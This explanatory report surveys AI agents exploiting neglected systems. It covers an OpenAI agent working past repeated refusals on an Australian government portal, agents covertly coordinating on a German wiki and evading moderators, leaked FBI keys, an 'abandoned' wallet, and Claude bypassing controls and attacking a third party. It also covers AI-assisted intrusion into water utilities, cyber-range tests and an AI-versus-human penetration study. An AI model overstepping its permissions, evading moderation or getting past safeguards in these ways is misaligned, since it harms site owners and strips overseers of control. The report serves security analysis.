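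Guest access probably seemed reasonable, since the portal existed to publish statistics. Services Australia had upgraded the portal 15 months before the agent arrived, so it was neither orphaned nor dormant. But the agency seems to have lacked up-to-date knowledge of how much a visitor without an account could do there.

The three main accounts describe the same visit quite differently:

| | Albanese's announcement | OpenAI's email | The Record's reading of archived pages |
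|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent got in | It found a way around blocks that had repeatedly refused its requests | It made the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, with no private account or password | It may have followed the site's own directions to the guest route |
| What it read | Non-public files, including internal file names | Parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files | File names and folder locations that the site's code may already have published |
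| What it wrote | Files on the internal server | A small test file, which it then read back | Possibly chart images, which the portal had created on every chart request since at least 2018 |

Alexander Martin's article appeared on 25 September, a few days before reports on the email's contents. The email supports part of his reading by confirming that the agent needed neither an account nor a password. It weakens his suggestion that the agent may have only followed the site's instructions. A chart image is a by-product of an ordinary request, but creating a small file and reading it back is a way to test what a server allows. Reading parts of program files also goes further than seeing their names. Services Australia's security staff also confirmed that there was a vulnerability.

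The email and the archived pages can both be right. It seems most likely that guest access got the agent to the reporting interface and a flaw there let it reach files that guests were not supposed to see. The portal would then have been a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, because the server had permission to read its own program files and used it for a visitor who had none. But the email's wording doesn't prove that this happened. The portal normally ran reporting programs on request, so "carry out instructions" could also describe ordinary use, and security staff use "vulnerability" for bad settings as well as programming errors.

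Agents' behaviour on other websites makes a real attack on the portal more plausible. Alexander Martin summarises an analysis that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published on the day of Albanese's announcement. Transluce used public records from a service that scans web addresses to show that agents had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the University of New Mexico's digital library and the statistics site Data USA in May and June. The agents used real attack techniques, although their tasks were ordinary data retrieval. Transluce linked them to groups of agents that researchers had already attributed to OpenAI, and OpenAI said that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was investigating. The Medicare agent had failed at the institute's site just before it tried the portal. Still, this evidence concerns the habits of similar agents and doesn't establish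 what the Medicare agent did at the portal.

The agent's activity logs could settle most of the dispute, but when Alexander Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released them, and OpenAI would not say more about the agent's technique or the blocks. It is therefore unclear why the agent's requests were refused. A rule may have protected particular files, or the cause may have been as trivial as a badly formed request. It is also unclear whether the weakness came with the 2025 upgrade or had existed for years, in which case other people may have found it before the agent did.

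Removing guest access would have closed this route, but people would then have had to log in to see public statistics. A better remedy would have been to apply least privilege by letting guests run only the published reports. This would have worked whether the agent exploited a flaw or followed the site's directions. Services Australia might also have found the problem by having someone without an account test the portal after the upgrade. Knight Capital skipped a similar test when it altered Power Peg in 2005.

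OpenAI could have prevented the incident by keeping the model off the live internet during training. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company has since done this and extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results).

### What "unauthorised" means when the owner does not know

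It is usually easy to decide whether access is authorised when an owner knows what its system permits, but Services Australia apparently did not know what its portal permitted. The portal's settings let anyone in as a guest, although the government considered some of the files non-public. The agency's security team did not confirm the weakness until five days after OpenAI's email arrived.

If authorisation depends on the server's settings, the agent was free to take whatever the server gave it, and any mistake an owner makes in those settings gives everyone permission. If it depends on the owner's intentions instead, a member of the public can break the rules by following a link, with no way to learn beforehand that anybody objected. Albanese called the files non-public in September, too late to guide a visitor in June.

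It seems more workable to ask what the visitor could tell from the site. Suppose the wholesaler puts its price list online and accidentally exposes its suppliers' invoices too. A customer who clicks on a file called "March" and sees an invoice has done nothing wrong. Another customer gets a message that the file is restricted and keeps altering the request until the invoice appears. The wholesaler was equally careless in both cases, and its server gave both customers the same file, but only the second customer knew that the firm didn't want them to have it.

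Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was unclear whether the incident was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". He could not see why "an AI agent reading a website" was attracting so much attention when the FBI appeared to have suffered one of the most consequential data breaches in history. He has a strong case about the amount of harm, since the portal held non-sensitive information and neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that the agent reached personal records. But "reading a website" doesn't cover creating a file on its server, and The Record published his comments before the email's contents became known.

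Albanese's account also suggests a reply that doesn't depend on the amount of harm. If the site repeatedly refused the agent, those refusals were a signal to stop, whatever the server eventually allowed. This reply works only if the agent could tell a refusal from a fault, because websites turn requests away for many reasons and retrying a page that fails to load is reasonable. But according to Coker, Albanese described the agent trying one technique after another until something worked, which is different from retrying.

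At least one other case suggests that an agent can recognise the signal and carry on. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents on a disclosure page. Forlini describes one in which an internal model was trying to get hospital-bed data from a government website that OpenAI does not name. After the site initially blocked it, the model questioned several times in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical, then bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data. An automated grader marked some of its responses correct and others incorrect, so training may have rewarded the behaviour.

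In another incident on the page, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete a test. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to pay. In its reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, noted that the wallet's details were public and the "funds could be stolen anytime", and later called the money "effectively abandoned". An agent that reasons this way will treat any orphaned account as free to use. An owner's carelessness or absence doesn't give whoever finds an account the right to use it. An agent also can't easily tell an abandoned account from one whose owner checks it twice a year.

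OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". This leaves open whether the missing authorisation was the Australian government's or OpenAI's. An agent needs both, because the owner of a website decides who may use it, and the company running the agent decides what the agent may do on other people's websites. OpenAI could have told its agents to stop and ask a person after an explicit refusal. An agent that broke this rule would be acting without authorisation even on a website whose owner had left everything open, so the rule would be useful where owners don't know what their systems permit.

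Albanese said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the incident to the Australian Federal Police.

### A dormant German wiki as a message board

The owners of DSEwiki, a German-language site for software developers, had invited anybody to edit it, but the site received only about 20 edits in a decade. On 4 September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts there. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and OpenAI acknowledged them as its own the day after the report.

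OpenAI had given these agents timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to pass each other answers and links, and some tried to predict which questions would come next. Agents in separate runs had also found a shared place to write in OpenAI's package service, but the wiki belonged to someone outside OpenAI.

Willison's timeline begins on 24 May, when the agents started posting on the wiki. A moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that one agent then posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. Visits from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. Nolan says the episode lasted roughly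 two months, but by Willison's dates it lasted about one.

The Nightingale researchers infer that OpenAI staff saw the wiki and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI knew about the episode more than ten weeks before the public did. The company has not said when it found out. It explained that it had treated misalignment, meaning models behaving in ways their developers did not intend, mainly as a research question to be covered in publications. Meanwhile, the wiki's moderators had been deleting the agents' posts, and OpenAI had not told the public what was happening.

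The wiki still let anyone edit it, although almost nobody did. This gave the agents a place to store text but no access to private data. The moderators could have made the wiki read-only or required approval for new contributors, but they had little reason to on a volunteer site with two edits a year. The wiki's settings allowed every post, and its owners wanted contributions from strangers, so a visitor might reasonably have assumed that one edit was welcome. The deletions made it clear that the agents' posts were not welcome, more clearly than an error message would have, because a person had looked at the posts and removed them.

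DSEwiki was one of several such sites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters count of ten more, where the agents' activity was closer to spam than hacking. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the volunteer group Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry course. These counts probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

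### Other people's keys to FBI crime statistics

Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found agents using exposed credentials on an FBI crime-statistics service. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reports that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's searched the open web for keys that people had left readable, then used them to download data. One key was on an obscure code-sharing page on GitHub.

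The service publishes crime figures for anyone to use, and almost anyone can get a key to it, so the agents gained no secrets this way. The researchers said that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database" and had only got around restrictions on bots. Such keys normally let a service recognise its users and limit how much each one takes. An agent that uses a stranger's key makes its requests look like the stranger's and may use up that person's allowance.

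The data were public and the FBI's system accepted the keys, but the people who had registered for them had not lent them to anyone. They could have prevented the misuse by keeping their keys out of public files, or ended it by rotating them. OpenAI could have removed the agents' reason to look for keys by registering one for the agents.

DeGraff also linked the agents to tens of thousands of requests for a single news page at Vanderbilt University. The requests left the agents' FBI queries and one user's key, which had already leaked once, in a log that anyone could read. If the key's owner had deleted the original leak without rotating the key, the copy in Vanderbilt's log would still have worked.

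### Anthropic's report on Claude

Anthropic has found similar behaviour in its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the cases into four categories, most of which have a counterpart among OpenAI's:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. This resembles what OpenAI's email describes at the Medicare portal.
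- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The FBI keys also stood between the agents and data, though in that case the data were free.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. As with DSEwiki, a site that accepts messages from strangers got one it didn't want.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages. The limits were part of Claude's own tool, so this behaviour could be unauthorised even if no website objected.

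IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online form to send a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields empty. A tip form has to be open to strangers, so tighter access would have defeated its purpose. A better safeguard would have been for Anthropic to keep the model from submitting real forms during testing.

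Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but they leave outsiders unable to check which leftovers Claude used or whether Anthropic is right that the effects were minimal.

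Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September. One of those incidents shows that instructing an agent to stop when it meets an obstacle is of little use if the software around it provides no working way to stop. In January, Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a hacking test when it accidentally made its target unreachable, according to ITPro. The model found that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a mistake in the test's configuration prevented it. It then attacked a machine belonging to an outside party, found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It kept collecting credentials until it used up its budget for the task.

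Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, much as OpenAI has for training and testing. These changes should protect neglected websites from the two companies' own experiments, but they don't cover the agents that customers run, many of which need the live web.

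## Old industrial control equipment in water and power

OpenAI's agents used neglected websites as a source of data and a place to leave messages. Neglected equipment at a waterworks or power station could let an agent start pumps and open valves. In January 2026, an attacker's AI agent found a likely route towards the plant at a Mexican water utility but could not log in.

### Why control equipment grows old in place

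A waterworks might use a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer built to run machinery, to keep its storage tank filled. Many times a second, the controller reads the water level from a sensor, runs its program and switches the pump on or off if needed. The program might start the pump when the water falls below two metres and stop it at four. Once the program works, the controller may run for twenty or thirty years with little attention, and by then the engineer who set it up has probably retired.

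Replacing the controller is difficult because the town needs water during the work. The new one may also behave slightly differently, and staff may not notice until the tank overflows. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that many operators of essential services are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt services that must keep running. Knight Capital could have retested Power Peg on any weekend, when the stock market was closed, but a waterworks has to supply water every day.

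Much of this equipment also dates from a time when only people in the building could send it commands. Modbus, a set of rules for messages between industrial devices, dates from 1979 and is still common. Its basic form cannot check who sent a message, so a controller will stop a pump in response to any correctly formed command to do so. This is ambient authority, because every machine that can reach the controller can command it.

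Vendors' remote connections are another way in. Small utilities rarely employ anyone who can repair a controller's program, so the manufacturer or a contractor often does it remotely. If nobody removes the connection when the contract ends, it remains usable, like Colonial's old VPN profile.

Operators have traditionally made up for these weaknesses by separating the plant's network from the office network, where staff read email and open attachments. The separation is seldom complete. Managers want to know how much water the plant pumped yesterday, so a computer called a gateway passes readings to the office network. Operators don't always know how many such links they have, which is one reason for the official guidance on listing plant equipment. Colonial shut down its pipeline because it doubted this separation.

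### The gateway at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI models to break into 11 Mexican government organisations and the municipal water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. The security firm Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files in late February and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine those about the utility. Dragos reported its findings on 6 May, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026).

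According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and repair the attack tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that the models had written. The largest was a 17,000-line program that Claude kept revising as parts of it failed. However, Gambit found that the attacker broke into several of the organisations manually, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

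The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that ran an industrial gateway called vNode and a platform for monitoring and controlling equipment through a web page. Although the attacker had given it no information about industrial systems, Claude recognised the server as a link towards the plant, rated it a valuable target and noticed that a single password protected it.

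Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords, combining factory defaults with guesses based on the utility. It ran a large automated series of login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the plant's systems.

Dragos stresses that Claude identified the gateway independently. This is true in that the attacker had not asked for industrial equipment, but the attacker had asked for a survey of the network, which is meant to pick out the machines worth attacking. The gateway was also a commercial product with published documentation, so Claude could recognise it without secret knowledge of the utility.

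The finding still matters because the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems. An intruder looking for government records could easily have overlooked a server with an unfamiliar product name. Claude explained what the server was within hours of getting access to the office network, whereas mapping a network by hand usually takes much longer.

The gateway seems to have been a working part of the utility's systems rather than a forgotten one. The login attempts failed because the password was neither a factory default nor easy to guess. A second login factor would have protected the gateway even if the attacker had guessed the password. Blocking ordinary office computers from reaching the login page would have prevented the attempts.

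Dragos concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that operators also need to monitor their plant networks. It sells such monitoring, and prevention worked in this case. But Dragos also argues against more alarming readings of the case, even though they might have helped its sales. It says it does not see AI autonomously disrupting infrastructure in real attacks, and that current models add no new techniques specific to industrial systems.

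### Default passwords at Polish energy sites

Attackers in Poland had much more success with factory-set passwords a few weeks earlier. On 29 December 2025, they attacked 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large combined heat and power plant, which generates electricity and uses the leftover heat to warm buildings for nearly half a million customers. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security incident response team. No AI agent is known to have taken part.

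At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through devices that served as both firewall and remote access point. These devices accepted logins from the internet without a second factor. Behind them, the attackers found controllers and communication equipment that still had their default passwords. They logged in and disabled the equipment by damaging its software. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely.

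A default password is exposed from the day of installation, because the manufacturer uses it on many units and often prints it in the manual. Newer equipment can have this problem too. Wind and solar farms are mostly newer than the waterworks with the thirty-year-old controller, but they usually run unattended, so after installation nobody has much reason to log in to a controller and notice that it still has its original password.

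The farms' owners could have closed the route by requiring a second login factor for remote access. Changing the controllers' passwords would have limited the damage if somebody got in anyway. Neither measure requires new controllers, but changing passwords at 30 remote sites takes time and requires knowing which devices are there.

Attackers had been in the heat and power plant's network for months when they tried to run a program that destroys data, but security software blocked it and customers kept their heating. This case supports Dragos' advice on detection better than the Mexican case does, because the preventive measures had already failed.

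In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also targeted a second heat and power plant that December. An investigation of more than three months found that the attack involved a private APN, a closed part of a mobile operator's network that companies use to connect remote devices without putting them on the public internet. CERT Polska had not seen attackers use this route before. A private APN stays private only as long as every device allowed to join it is in trusted hands, but engineers may reasonably think of it as part of the plant's own wiring and give the devices on it little other protection.

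Investigators disagree about who was responsible. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* says that CERT Polska identified a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, while Dragos and the security firm ESET suggested a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Either would be an experienced state group, yet the attackers used passwords that anyone with the manual could have tried.

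Claude tried the same kind of password in Mexico. An agent with the Polish attackers' access to the farms would probably have got into some of the controllers too, without any new technique. This suggests that the strength of one password affected the outcome more than whether a person or an agent tried it.

### What agents achieved in the Cooling Tower simulation

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how well agents can carry out an industrial attack from start to finish in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The agent starts with access to the network and has to get through ordinary computer systems before it reaches the controls.

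The AI Security Institute usually reports Cooling Tower alongside The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company's office network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The results come from its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and the later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Reported | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
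|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the same of GPT-5.5. These early failures therefore do not show whether industrial equipment can stop AI agents. The newer version of Mythos Preview got through the control steps at least three times.

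Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute limited each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). It expects models would do better with more, so an attacker willing to pay for a longer attempt might succeed more often.

The May result appears to be the latest published for Cooling Tower, and models have improved considerably since. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved a harder range in every completed run. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a corporate network, not a power station. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, failed every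 attempt at Zero Energy.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It also notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, a model this good at hacking ordinary computer systems would probably complete Cooling Tower more often than Mythos Preview did, because those systems stopped earlier models there.

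The institute notes that its April ranges had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have. Models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The ranges are therefore easier to attack than a well-defended network, but these differences may matter less at a small utility where nobody watches the network at night.

Mistakes also matter more in a real plant. Sabin reports that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt them. An agent that crashes a simulated controller can usually try something else, but if it crashes the controller at a waterworks, the pump may stop and an engineer will come to find out why. That could end the attack, but the town might also lose its water. A range that records only completed attacks will not count this harm.

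### Whether obscurity protects old plants

Old plants have long been partly protected by how difficult they are to understand. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that the expertise and effort needed to attack operational technology often discouraged hackers, and that AI is dramatically lowering this barrier. The Mexican case fits that description up to the gateway's login page. Several recent tests concern what an agent might do beyond that point.

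In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen tested advanced models on industrial systems in an isolated laboratory. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models achieved all eight attack goals and moved a robot arm within minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) adds that the systems were unfamiliar to the models, which adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a compromised point at the network's edge, the models reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes another test, which showed that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on programmable logic controllers that water utilities use.

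The security company Frenos got more mixed results when it asked ten models to plan industrial attacks. Sabin reports that three of them produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best foreign model with downloadable weights and 5.2% for the best American one. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker ones lacked the ability, refused the task or were limited by the simple software Frenos used to guide them.

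Booz Allen and Frenos both work in security and benefit from concern about it. Frenos also tested attack plans rather than actual attacks, and it gave the models information about their targets. Its test is therefore a poor measure of how well obscurity protects a plant, because obscurity works by withholding that information. Booz Allen's test is better evidence because the models had to explore their targets themselves.

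An agent can learn how a product works from its manual, but the manual does not describe the site. It may explain how a controller stores a number, but not that the number sets the chlorine dose at a particular waterworks. If the engineer who chose the number has retired and left no record, an agent has to guess, as Meta's agents did with the company's data pipeline. An attacker who wants to change the dose without the operators noticing needs to identify the number correctly.

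Even this protection may weaken if the attacker has time. An agent that watches the network could work out which output runs the pump by noticing that the water level rises whenever that output is on. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that "AI doesn't have the problem with patience". Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin said that agents can already study large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. The task would need both abilities, but neither statement is evidence that an agent has worked out how a real plant operates this way.

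An attacker who only wants to break something needs much less knowledge. The attackers in Poland could disable a controller without understanding how the wind farm used it. Missing documentation may even make such an attack worse for the owner, who has to rebuild the controller's program without a record of it.

### What physical safety systems can stop

Physical safety systems are a better defence than obscurity. A relief valve on a boiler opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller is doing. At the waterworks, a float in the tank could cut the pump's power before the water reached the top. Neither device has a login or reads messages, so even an agent with complete control of the network cannot disable them through it. Like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, they work regardless of what caused the problem.

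These devices protect against particular dangers, such as a boiler explosion, usually by releasing pressure or shutting something down. A safe shutdown can still cut off a town's water, which may be all an attacker wants. The float also does not protect against a wrong dose of chlorine, which needs its own sensor and limit.

Some safety systems are computers on the plant's network. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Their tampering caused a fault, and the controllers failed safely by shutting the plant down. If the tampering had worked, it might have kept the controllers from responding to a real emergency. A purely mechanical safety device avoids this risk, but it can fail if somebody disconnected it during a repair years ago and nobody has tested it since.

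An owner's own AI agent could also cause trouble. Suppose the waterworks asks one to remove unused settings from its controllers, and the agent finds a value labelled "spare" that an engineer put to use in 2003. The agent has permission to access the controllers, and the manual also lists the value as spare. Obscurity makes an accident more likely here, because the only person who knows what the value does has left. If the agent deleted it, the float would still stop the tank from overflowing.

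## AI agents and professional testers on a university network

Booz Allen and the AI Security Institute tested agents in laboratories and simulated networks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a live university network with real neglected equipment and nothing planted by the researchers. With the university's permission, ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the network, and the best agent came second. The paper does not name the university, but Jones (2025) identifies it as Stanford in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*.

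### The network, the safeguards and the scoring

The university's computer science networks contained about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (sections with their own address ranges). Seven subnets were open to the internet and five required a VPN. The university already scanned for known flaws every month and set deadlines for fixing them.

Each human tester received $2,000, a virtual machine and an account with a student's permissions. They had access for four days and could work for up to ten hours. The agents used the same virtual machine. ARTEMIS, an agent that Lin and colleagues built for the study, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

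Testing a network that people depend on can do damage, since a large scan alone may overload a service. Lin and colleagues banned destructive actions, and a member of their team watched the agents at all times and could stop an agent, shut down its machine or cut its connection. Someone from the university's IT department also monitored the network. No agent went outside the permitted addresses, and the university fixed all the reported weaknesses before publication.

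A finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and to exploit. A tester who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it got no exploitation points and lost a fifth of their value from the score. For example, if a critical flaw was worth 8 points for severity, 2 for detection and 5 for exploitation, a tester would score 15 for exploiting it and 9 for only confirming it.

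### How ARTEMIS and the other agents ranked

In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among other models, up to eight at once in this study. A separate part of the program tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Lin and colleagues ran one version entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5. The other version rotated among supervisors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the delegated work.

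| Tester | Place out of 15 | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-placed human | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-placed human | 13 | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

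The mixed version's second place doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third by number of valid findings. But it beat the next human by only 5.2 points, less than the severity points for one critical finding, and each version had only one run. The winner also had the advantage of studying the network from outside before receiving a virtual machine.

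The software around a model made a large difference to its results. GPT-5 beat half of the human testers when run in ARTEMIS, two when run in Codex and none when run in CyAgent. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. Three other agents found nothing, because Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo, a research system, stalled while surveying the network. ARTEMIS ran on the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA without any refusals, so a model's refusal in one product is weak evidence that it will refuse in another.

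The agents were less reliable than the human testers. The testers submitted 71 reports, of which 69 were valid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which 15 were valid, one was a duplicate and six were wrong. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password because the server returned a normal page. That page was the login form, which the server shows again after a failed attempt.

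Jones writes that agents can outperform most professionals "at a fraction of the cost", but neither version of the agent did both. The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour but beat only five of the ten humans. The mixed version beat nine but cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 Lin and colleagues give for a professional. These figures cover only the use of the models, not the person who watched the agent. An organisation testing its own live systems would probably also need someone to do this.

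### Old equipment and default passwords among the findings

Lin and colleagues list the findings by title, except for Codex's. The list contains 92 valid findings from ranked testers: 69 from the humans, 15 from ARTEMIS and 8 from CyAgent. It also has five rows for an unranked agent, which we exclude. We count a finding as a leftover if its title mentions a default password or login, or describes something as outdated, legacy, deprecated or unpatched. By that rule, 31 of the 92 findings, about a third, were leftovers.

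| Leftover named in the title | Humans | ARTEMIS | CyAgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default password on a Dell server-management device | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Default password on other equipment | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Outdated Dell server-management device or program | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Outdated website plug-in | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other outdated software or encryption | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| All leftovers | 22 | 5 | 4 | 31 |

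A server-management device is a small computer inside a server that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely. Anyone who controls the device can usually take over the server. Lin and colleagues rated at least 11 of the 14 default-password findings as critical, although using a password from the manual takes little skill.

The 31 findings are separate reports, and several describe the same weakness. Six human testers reported a default password on a Dell device, and some of them must have found the same one. The rule also misses some leftovers, such as a Dell management program whose login could be bypassed. The title of that finding doesn't mention the program's age, although Lin and colleagues elsewhere call such servers outdated.

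More importantly, a title doesn't show whether people had forgotten the equipment, because a server with a default password can still have an owner who uses it every day. The list therefore shows how much equipment was old or had never been set up properly, but not how much was orphaned or undocumented.

Leftovers made up about a third of the findings for both the humans and ARTEMIS, so there is no sign that the agent depended on them more than people did. But ARTEMIS found one case of neglect that no human reported. Some research servers let anyone log in to their file-sharing service and were already hosting malware, apparently because someone else had found them earlier.

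The university's monthly scans and patching rules had not removed these weaknesses. This is consistent with the hygiene view, because changing the factory password is a basic security control.

### The server that browsers would not open

One of the Dell management devices had a modern login page, and six of the ten human testers got in with the default password. An older device had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load the login page, and the testers who tried it gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they worked through a command line and did not need a browser.

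Browsers block outdated encryption to protect their users from eavesdroppers. The browser's refusal did not protect the server, which would have accepted a login from anyone who reached it by other means. The human testers also had a command line and could have used it, but moving on was reasonable given that they had ten hours and thousands of other machines to examine.

Obscurity of this kind can protect a machine by making it not worth a person's time to investigate. It worked against skilled professionals whose job was to find such machines. It failed against ARTEMIS because the agent needed almost no effort to get past the obstacle.

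The broken page may also have kept the university's own staff out. An administrator who can't open a device's settings in a browser is less likely to notice its default password or change it. If nobody needed the device, the university could have removed the risk by taking it off the network. Otherwise, it could have changed the password and let only administrators' computers connect to the device.

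### What ARTEMIS missed

Eight of the ten humans found that anybody on the network could take control of certain Windows machines without a password. The machines were connected to TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen on a web page and passes on mouse clicks and typing. ARTEMIS found the TinyPilot page but had trouble using a graphical interface, so it searched online for known flaws in the product instead. It reported some minor faults in the page's settings and moved on, missing the critical weakness.

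Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four weaknesses it had missed if it had some help. They gave the GPT-5 version five levels of hint for each, from a detailed description down to the machine's address alone, and up to two hours per attempt. It found the right weakness in 8 of 20 attempts and found each of the four at least once. With the most detailed hints it succeeded in three of four cases, and with only the address in one. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had the technical skill to exploit these weaknesses but often failed to recognise them. (They write that it found the TinyPilot weakness only with the two strongest levels of hint, but their table shows a success with the address alone and a failure with the strongest hint.)

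ARTEMIS also tended to submit a finding as soon as it had one, while the best humans used a finding to get further into the network. But the human who came third overall noticed a directory server worth investigating, made a note to return to it and never did. ARTEMIS could send another model to look at such a server immediately. An organisation that relied on only one kind of tester would have missed something critical.

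### How far the result carries over

The study covered only one network, and a university's computer science department probably has more odd equipment and looser rules than a bank, so the share of leftovers could be quite different elsewhere. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten humans and one run per agent are too few for reliable statistical comparisons.

The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. This made the work easier for everyone, but perhaps especially for ARTEMIS, which attacked several targets at once and might have set off more alarms. The ten-hour limit may also have favoured the agents, since professional tests usually last one or two weeks, which would have given people time to return to what they had noted.

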